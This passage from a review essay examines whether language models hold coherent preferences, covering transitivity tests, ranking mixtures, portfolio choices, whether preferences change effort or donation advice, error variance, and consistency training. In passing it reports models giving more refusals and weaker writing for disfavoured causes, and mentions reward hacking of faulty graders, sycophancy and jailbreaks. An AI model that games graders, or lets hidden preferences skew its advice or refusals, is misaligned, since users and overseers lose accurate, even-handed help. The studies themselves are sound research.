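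This also makes the base model's 10.1% hard to interpret. The researchers scored that model by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers rather than by sampled answers, and exact probabilities almost never tie from one step to the next. A base model that barely reacted to a ladder might assign 31.2%, 31.4% and 31.3% to its first three steps and fail, while a chat model that preferred the other statement just as steadily would score 0, 0 and 0, and pass. Since 87% of the base model's curves rose significantly, the low pass rate is weak evidence that post-training creates coherence.

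### Reasoning and size

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models and lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The gains were largest in the GPT-5.4 family, at 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model use evaluative knowledge it already has.

Part of the gain may arise because reasoning makes a model more decisive about which of two statements it prefers. More of its curves would then stay at 0 or 100% throughout, and such curves pass without showing any response to the improvements. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant rise by 9 to 12 points. Counting passes only among curves that rise would help to separate this explanation from the more favorable one.

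Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full-sized GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, passed on 60.0% and 58.2% of curves without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers conjecture that training a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) makes its preferences more orderly, but they did not test this.

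The result conflicts with the finding in *Utility Engineering* that coherence rises with capability, but the conflict is limited. That study compared 23 models by exam score, while the evidence on size here comes mainly from three models of one family. Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the ladder test, also had the highest pass rate.

### Where the failures concentrate

Pass rates varied with the subject of the ladder. Without reasoning, they averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning, the first two hardly changed (39% and 43%), while life and species rose to 89%. The researchers think that models are least consistent on subjects where the people who wrote their training data disagree most.

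The sample is too small to support this. Religion has one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four, compared with 29 for US politics. Every model was tested on the same ladders, so one badly worded step about religion would lower the average for all of them.

The researchers also left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $10 or $100, because they wanted to vary quality. Models would probably have passed more often on a series of increasing dollar amounts. The overall pass rate therefore measures performance on a harder task, in which the model has to judge how much better one description is than another.

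### Why a good fit and a low pass rate can both be true

A curve passes only if none of its six steps falls. If each step independently had a 91.7% chance of not falling, the chance of passing would be 0.917⁶, or 59.5%, which matches the average pass rate. Under the same assumption, the chance per step would be about 96% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 80% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning.

Real steps are not independent, but simple counting gives a similar range. About 40.5% of curves failed, so 93.3% of all steps would have held if each failed curve had exactly one fall, and 86.5% if each had two.

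In *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out majority choices. That figure covers single choices between outcomes, while the ladder figures cover changes from one step to the next. It also tolerates small errors. If a win rate drops from 95% to 90%, the majority choice stays the same and the utilities still predict it correctly, but the curve fails. A model's single choices can therefore be quite predictable even when the model is unlikely to get through a long chain of related choices without a contradiction.

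Ajayi and colleagues found the same combination in their own data. They fitted a regression to each ladder that predicted a model's choices from the step number and the identity of the comparison statement:

P(model chooses the ladder's outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × (step − 4) + c))

Here a sets how often the ladder's original outcome wins, b measures the effect of moving up one step, and c adjusts for how hard the comparison statement is to beat. The researchers then shuffled the step numbers and refitted the regression 200 times. For 95% of ladders, the real step numbers predicted held-out choices significantly better than the shuffled ones. The models therefore respond to improvements, but their preferences lack an order that holds at every step.

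### Can noise around one ranking explain the failures?

Mazeika and colleagues treated variation in a model's answers as noise around one set of utilities. Chawla and colleagues tested a version of this idea on seven open models, using 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the request, and the options were labeled with random letters.

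The test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. In the first section's example, a model picks A over C 60% of the time when the condition requires at least 80%, so it falls 20 points short. The researchers averaged this shortfall over all sets of three items:

shortfall = average of max(0, max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C))

Sampling alone produces some shortfall, even in a chooser with one stable ranking. To estimate how much, the researchers ordered the items by Borda count (average win rate) and fitted a curve that predicts win rate from the gap in Borda count. The only constraint on the curve was that a larger gap never lowered the predicted win rate. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared their shortfalls with the shortfall in the real data.

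The real shortfall was nearly always significantly larger. It stayed significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order of presentation separately, so neither can explain it. In one case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

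Within fixed wordings and orders, the typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excesses deserve little weight, because a gap in Borda count only approximates a gap in underlying scores.

The test also rules out less than Chawla and colleagues claim. They include the Thurstonian model used in *Utility Engineering* among the models it rejects, but that model lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it can violate the condition. It cannot, however, produce a majority cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

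### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one from answer to answer. Two rankings are enough to violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C 60% of the time and C-A-B the other 40%. It always picks A over B and picks B over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to pick A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

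Their mixture model gives each ranking k a weight πₖ, a set of scores rₖ and a chance αₖ of ignoring the scores and flipping a coin:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)))]

With one ranking and no coin flips, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised each fit by an effective number of rankings, e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ranking k. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 99% and 1% count as about 1.06. Asterisks in the table mark fits that did not converge properly.

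| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
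| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human answers come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The main ranking in the human mixture, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favors sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the first. The human mixture pools answers from many people, so its rankings may belong to different individuals. But if a single model has two rankings, one user who asks it the same question twice could get an answer from each.

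Comparing overall rankings can hide these differences. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS 20B rank the people in the moral dilemmas similarly on average, but some of their component rankings disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differ on average but have similar component rankings.

### Are the extra rankings real?

The main evidence for multiple rankings is that they predict preferences better. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates from the rest. The mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations, the advantage was small or absent, although some of those fits found three or more rankings. Finding more rankings therefore may not improve prediction much.

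The counts are uncertain near the upper limit of five. To check their method, Chawla and colleagues simulated data from known mixtures of rankings and tried to recover them. They recovered a single ranking almost perfectly (correlation 1.00 with the true scores). With five rankings, the correlation was 0.95 in the example they show, with most of the error in the rankings with low weights. Recovery was worst when there were many similar rankings or a lot of coin-flipping. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas and OLMo's 4.86 on city populations are in the range where recovery is less reliable, and the method cannot count more than five rankings, so both figures are better read as "several" than as "five".

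Different mixtures of rankings can also produce identical data. A model that ranks three options A-B-C half the time and C-B-A the other half will pick each option in every pair 50% of the time. So will a model that alternates equally between B-A-C and C-A-B, or one that has no ranking and picks at random. The fitting procedure uses only how often each item beat each other item, so it has to rely on its statistical assumptions to choose between these explanations. The researchers accept that the rankings need independent confirmation, for example from the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

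In eight of the 28 fits to language models, the mixture reduced to a single ranking. One of these was the fit to Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but the model's choices there failed the test for a single noisy ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore cause those inconsistencies. The paper mentions two possible causes that it did not model. A chooser might compare different pairs on different qualities, as Tversky's participants did with gambles, or its errors might be correlated across similar items.

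The results on factual questions also count against treating every ranking as a set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1's dominant ranking placed Denver 41st out of 50, while two others placed it third, close to New York. Denver is 19th. These differences suggest that the model's estimates of Denver's population are unstable, and a mixture fitted to moral choices could reflect similar instability on particular items.

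### Testing the mixture without fitting it

There is a way to check the idea that a model draws from several rankings without estimating what they are. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, and each answer follows some transitive ranking. At least 40% of the rankings it draws must then place A above B and B above C, so it must pick A over C at least 40% of the time. In general,

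P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

In a Condorcet cycle with three equal groups, P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both 2/3, but P(A over C) is only 1/3. These preferences meet this condition with equality (1/3 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1) but violate weak stochastic transitivity, which here requires P(A over C) to be at least 1/2.

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested both conditions on ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They presented five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including Tversky's, in six formats. For each condition, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis required the condition to hold, and the other allowed any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence of a violation.

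Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell that low, ten for the mixture condition and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-tuned models, seven of them from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the answers more variable. Format also mattered, since six of the violations occurred when the question gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the gambles were the same in every format.

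The base models' lack of violations may not show that their preferences are consistent. The researchers made each model answer with a single token and then combined the two orders of presentation. A model that chose at random, or always picked the first gamble, would therefore choose each gamble in a pair half the time. This pattern satisfies the mixture condition, since 50% is well above 50% + 50% − 100%, even though only about 5% of all possible patterns of choice probabilities for five gambles do. A model can fail this test only if it has definite preferences, and fine-tuned models may be more likely to have them.

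### Portfolios and a useless third option

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model answered with one letter and no reasoning. For the seven open models, they used internal scores, called logits, to measure, without repeated sampling, how strongly each model favoured an answer. For the five commercial models, they relied on repeated choices or published probabilities.

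The results for the paper's six tests range from perfect scores to almost complete failure.

| Test | What the model should do | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios equally | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a higher return with less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Switch preference somewhere between a worse and a better portfolio | 1.000 for all |
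| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857–1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

Several of these terms have different meanings here than in the first section. "Completeness" measures whether the model follows the answer format, so a high score does not show whether it has a judgment about every pair. The continuity test moves gradually from one portfolio to another instead of mixing gambles. It is easy to pass because the model already prefers one end of the path to the reference portfolio, and the reference portfolio to the other end. The last test checks independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.

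Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. Given two identical portfolios, they put at least 95% of their probability on one of the two labels. This costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are the same, but a bias that strong could also determine the choice between two that are almost the same. For most of the other tests, Buchanan and Foster cancelled this bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

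The score for irrelevant alternatives is 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds between the first two portfolios change when the third appears. A score of 0.920 means that the odds changed by about 17%, while Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 means that they changed by a factor of about 15. A model that favoured one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 would still favour it by about 65 to 1 if its odds fell by that factor. The researchers conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the instability affects choices only when two options are close.

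The index also gives more decisive models lower scores for the same disturbance. With the risk term held fixed, one extra percentage point of return multiplies Gemma 4's odds of choosing a portfolio by about 4.4, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.04. If a third option shifted each model's view of the first portfolio by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, Gemma 4 would score 0.37 and Llama 0.98. Llama's actual score of 0.920, the highest of any model, may therefore partly reflect its weak preferences.

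Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

U = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011, and the function explained 89–98% of the variation in the open models' scores. A model with a β of 0.003 would choose a 10% expected return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 6% expected return with a standard deviation of 10%, while a model with a β of 0.011 would choose the 6% return. Both models can be consistent, but an investor who delegated the decision would get a different portfolio depending on which one they used.

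### The order of preferences and their strength

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies arises because they measure different things. Tests based only on which option a model usually prefers find few contradictions. Song and colleagues found one violation of weak stochastic transitivity in 300 tests, and most of Buchanan and Foster's models scored above 0.95 on transitivity. Tests that also depend on how strongly a model prefers an option, such as those for strong stochastic transitivity and the irrelevant third portfolio, find many more. The ladder test combines the two kinds, because either a complete reversal or a small drop that leaves the favourite unchanged can make a curve fail.

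Consistency also depends on the kind of option. Some of the clearest reversals involved moral dilemmas and descriptions of world events. Unlike gambles and portfolios, these don't have two numerical attributes and a fairly obvious rule for combining them. A model that scores perfectly on portfolios could still make inconsistent choices in dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

The exchange rates between lives in the previous section depend on how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, which is less stable than the order in which it ranks them. The claim that a model prefers fewer deaths to more depends only on that order.

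In Buchanan and Foster's results, the larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models did slightly better than the smaller ones on transitivity but worse on irrelevant alternatives. On the second test, Llama's score fell from 0.920 at 8 billion parameters to 0.763 at 70 billion, and Qwen's fell from 0.644 at 8 billion to 0.322 at 14 billion. Both larger models also had stronger preferences, which by itself lowers that score. If greater capability mainly makes models more decisive, it would reduce cycles caused by near-random answers without making the strength of their preferences any steadier.

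All of these tests force the model to choose, so some failures may come from pairs where it has no settled preference, a possibility discussed in a later section. Others may come from its beliefs about probabilities. The gambles and portfolios state their odds, but in most real decisions a model has to estimate them. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* studies this problem in medical diagnosis and derives conditions under which a model's reported probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Suppose a model recommends treatment when it reports a 30% chance of disease but advises against it at 60%, with the same costs and benefits. If treatment becomes more worthwhile as the disease becomes more likely, no utility function can explain both decisions, so either the model is not basing its advice on the probabilities it reports or it is not maximising expected utility.

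## Do the preferences a model states guide what it does?

In most of the tests so far, the model's choice had no consequences. People show what they value partly by what they will work for, and models might too. If so, a model should write a better essay when a good essay would bring about something it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models and found no reliable effect.

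### Working for a preferred outcome

The researchers first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's forced choices between outcomes, as in *Utility Engineering*. Some outcomes were political policies, and the rest were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Saving more lives of a given kind nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

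Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompts presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers paired two prompts for each task, one naming an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

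The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%). Win rates for individual tasks ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and every confidence interval included 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome.

The overall figure is stronger evidence than the number of positive combinations out of 28. The judges declared a tie on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, which left about 138 decided pairs per combination. After correction for 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of about 64% to count as positive, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect in one model.

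### Could the test have detected an effect?

A null result means little if nothing could have changed the writing's quality, or if the judges could not have noticed a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran other comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| Text compared | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
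| Told to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome named | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Children's hospital, no effort instruction | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The effort instruction significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed features that a program can count, making incident reports about 66 words longer on average. Both prompts in that comparison included a promise to fund care at a children's hospital, so the promise cannot explain the difference.

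Harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons, made the writing worse even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models were not simply ignoring the sponsor's cause. The last row of the table shows that the models could also have written better for the outcomes they preferred. Those outcomes did no better than the children's hospital prompt, which the effort instruction easily beat.

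Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not produce an effect either. A larger gap in utility did not reliably lead to a larger advantage, though the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. In an online discussion of the results, the researchers attributed this to the policy outcomes, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low but no better for those they ranked high. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and mass deportation. Strong aversion may therefore affect a model's work even if attraction does not, but safety training could have produced both the low ranking and the weaker writing.

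### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed the offer. The harmful outcomes show that they reacted to the text, but a model can react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that a sponsor exists. The researchers replied that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion and more often took the offer at face value. That is some evidence of belief, though the researchers relied on other language models to interpret the reasoning.

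Another possibility is that the models give every request the effort it seems to need, whoever benefits. Post-training rewards good answers regardless of the cause they serve. A model can infer from an instruction to try harder that the user wants something more elaborate, but it can't infer anything about the text the user wants from a promised donation. The prompts also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic. A salaried translator who cares far more about one charity than another might still translate equally well for both, but her preference would show in her own donations.

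The contrast between outcomes was also mild in one respect, because in three of the four groups both outcomes saved lives, and the less preferred one often just saved fewer. A model would have had no reason to do bad work for either outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured through forced choices do not act as incentives, and that preferences that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their evidence for the tasks and models they tested, which did not include the most capable models available. The second is weaker, because a model can act on a preference without working harder for it, for example when it recommends how to spend someone else's money.

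### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models' preferences predict the donation advice they give. They asked five leading models to compare every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rank correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was 0.94–0.98, where 1 means the same order. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation between their preferences and the amounts they gave was 0.80–0.91.

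Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences. Their preferences matched their advice even more closely than they matched the models' direct rankings of the recipients (0.91–0.92), though the direct rankings covered only half the list. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that believed one charity does more good would favor it in both answers, even with no desire to see it funded. The distinction hardly matters to the user, since the ranking affects where the money goes either way.

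Models often refuse to give such advice, so the researchers had made them begin with a statement of compliance. They then removed this opening and counted how many attempts each model needed to give a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for lower-ranked recipients, with correlations of 0.57–0.83. In three models, 96–99% of refusals involving the most preferred quarter of recipients described the choice as a personal decision, compared with 51–61% for the least preferred quarter, where more refusals cited a need to stay neutral. Controversy could account for much of this, because a model may both rank a controversial organisation low and hesitate to discuss it.

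Evidence that preferences affect the quality of work was much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required a series of actions, Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model.

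That last result may not generalise. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a multi-step task leading to a donation depends on who receives the donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, because a model that gives up early on a task it would have failed anyway gets the same success score as one that keeps trying and fails.

### Choices with more freedom or more at stake

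In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models usually named their highest-utility option when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did so only 36.6% of the time, and across models the share rose steeply with exam score (correlation 0.87). This agreement shows that the fitted utilities don't come only from the two-option format. But a model might name the most famous painting in an open answer, and also choose it in every pair, because it thinks of that painting first, and more capable models know more about which paintings are famous.

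Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work to real estate work, and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This is better evidence that preferences guide behaviour than a choice between imaginary events, because the choice determined what the model did next. It does not conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, since a model can consistently pick one task over another and still do both equally well.

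The evidence from games is more mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that fitted preferences to models' answers outside the games, then used those preferences to predict final-round results. The final round has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes varied with the game and the model.

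### Changing the format of the answer

If a preference is to guide behaviour, it has to hold when the model responds in a different format. One small informal experiment tested this by having GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between two tasks at a time from a list of twelve. The list included writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning attacks on nuclear plants and doing nothing. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced them to pick one option. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the choices and set the rating for doing nothing to zero.

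Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size often differed substantially. This is partly because both models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left less data on those tasks. For some tasks, though, the difference was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings could explain. Free text also lets a model reason before it decides, which may have changed some of its choices.

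The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating tended to rise with the sum of the ratings of its parts, but Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. A utility function that only adds up the value of each task can't produce that pattern, but one that penalizes a second task could. The experiment covered two models and twelve tasks, and the models never had to do the tasks they chose, so the results are only suggestive. They are consistent with the previous section's finding that the order of a model's preferences is steadier than their strength.

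### Systematic and random failures

A preference that guided behaviour should push a model's actions in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent in this way. They split it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The term describes variation across repeated attempts at a task, not whether the model's preferences fit a ranking.

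Suppose a model writes code that fails 40% of a set of tests on average. If it fails the same tests every time, all the error is systematic. If instead each test fails at random on 40% of attempts, bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so 60% of the error is random.

The researchers sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The share of error that was random rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a larger random share even though its accuracy was about the same, so difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern.

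Model size had no uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic, while on the hardest ones the random share stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. The random share can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. In the example above, raising the pass rate on every test from 60% to 90% would also raise the random share from 60% to 90%, while reducing total error by three quarters.

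When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answer probabilities over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. With the figures above, averaging four attempts would cut variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and its share of the error from 60% to 27%. An agent acting in the world often cannot average attempts this way, because it cannot undo its first attempt and start again.

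Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only in part, because random results do not rule out a stable goal. A chess player who always wants to win still loses in many different ways. A systematic error does not require a goal either, since a model with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer every time.

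The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believed that training had not rewarded the models for the wrong behavior on these tasks. They say that when the training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could make up most of the remaining errors as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Reward hacking is one such failure, and a model that has learned to satisfy a faulty grader may do so more reliably as it improves.

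## Can a model be trained to have consistent preferences?

Letting a model reason before it answers often makes its choices more consistent, but the effect depends on the model and lasts only while it reasons. Training could make a more lasting change, but scoring each answer separately cannot reward agreement between answers, as the first section explained. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose scoring the answers to related questions together.

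Their consistency function, φ, gives a group of answers 0 if they fit together and −1 if they don't. In the simplest version, training maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Developers could also make consistency a strict requirement, or find the closest answer probabilities that satisfy it and train the model towards those. Fitting together need not mean being the same. Two wordings of one question should get the same answer, while a statement and its negation should get opposite ones.

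The φ term alone favours whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose a model independently answers "yes" with probability q to each of two wordings of a question. It contradicts itself with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% if q is 0.5, 42% if q is 0.7 and 18% if q is 0.9. A model that starts at 0.7 therefore becomes more consistent by moving towards always answering "yes", even if the right answer is "no".

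A model that declined every question would never contradict itself. To avoid such empty solutions, Pres and colleagues want developers to also reward helpful, specific answers or limit how far the model drifts from its starting point.

### Penalties from theorems

Developers still need a rule for deciding which answers are consistent with each other. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) takes its rules from representation theorems, which state exactly when some set of probabilities or utilities could explain a chooser's behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one, but it covers preferences over every possible gamble, and a developer can only ask a limited number of questions. Andrews therefore chooses three theorems that apply to a finite set of answers and turns each into a penalty.

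The first theorem, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone who bet on those beliefs would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that such a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book, is possible exactly when no probability distribution fits the answers. The penalty is the seller's largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which here is 10 cents (20 cents on two $1 bets).

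The developer can compute this penalty without knowing whether it rained, because the two events are constructed so that exactly one will happen. The other two penalties also use only the questions and the model's answers, so a program can generate as many test problems as the developer wants without human labels.

### A contradiction between two purchases

The second penalty uses Afriat's theorem, which Seror also used to test moral choices. The model receives a budget and the prices of two goods, and chooses how much of each to buy. Suppose it makes these two purchases:

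| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 2 and 4 | $10 | $8 |
| $2 and $1 | 4 and 2 | $10 | $8 |

In the first purchase, the model chose (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) and had $2 left over, which reveals a preference for (2, 4). In the second, it chose (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) and had $2 left over, which reveals the opposite preference. No utility function in which more of the goods is better can explain both choices.

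Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. To compute it, we multiply each budget by a fraction e before checking what else the model could have bought. If e is 0.9, each budget shrinks to $9 and the other bundle still costs less, at $8, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither choice reveals a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest e that removes the contradiction, which here is 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

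The penalty changes gradually, so training can reward partial improvement. If the model bought (2.4, 3.8) and (3.8, 2.4) instead, it would still spend $10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost $8.60, and the penalty would fall to 0.14.

The index can miss a contradiction when a bundle bought under one budget costs exactly the whole of another. Suppose the second purchase had been (4, 3), for $11. The first budget would have exactly covered it, and the second would have covered (2, 4) with $3 left over, so the choices still conflict. But any cut to the first budget puts (4, 3) out of reach, so the index is 1 and the penalty is 0. Andrews proves that if prices vary randomly over a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget, the chance of such a tie is zero.

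### Beliefs and preferences together

A model could pass both tests and still act as though its beliefs changed between decisions. Suppose it buys some tickets that pay $3 each if it rains tomorrow and others that pay $3 each if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets cost $1, the model buys 6 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. When the prices are reversed and its budget is larger, it buys 10 rain tickets and 15 dry ones.

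If each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the one before, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The purchases still pass Afriat's test, because the first budget of $16 was too small to buy the second set of tickets.

A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito can be used to detect the problem. It gives the condition under which a single set of beliefs and a single utility function for money could explain every purchase, assuming each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. The condition applies to groups of pairs, each matching a larger payoff with a smaller one, where each kind of weather and each purchase appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the price ratio is the price of the larger payoff divided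 by the price of the smaller, and the ratios in a group must not multiply to more than 1. In the example, each purchase favours the ticket that costs twice as much, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the condition.

In calculating the penalty, one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. In both purchases the smaller payoff is two thirds of the larger one, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 2/3, and the penalty is 1/3.

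Andrews reports no experiments with these penalties and relies on other researchers' results to argue that training might reduce incoherence. Some of those results suggest that there may be little incoherence to correct in easy cases. In a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index in four kinds of budget problem. But each problem had only two goods and the researchers used relatively few budgets, so a harder test could reveal more contradictions.

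### Answering alike with and without a cue

The theorems show when answers conflict, but not which answer to keep. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's answer to a plain question as the standard. They then add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as a user saying they like a particular wrong answer, and train the model to respond as it would have without the cue.

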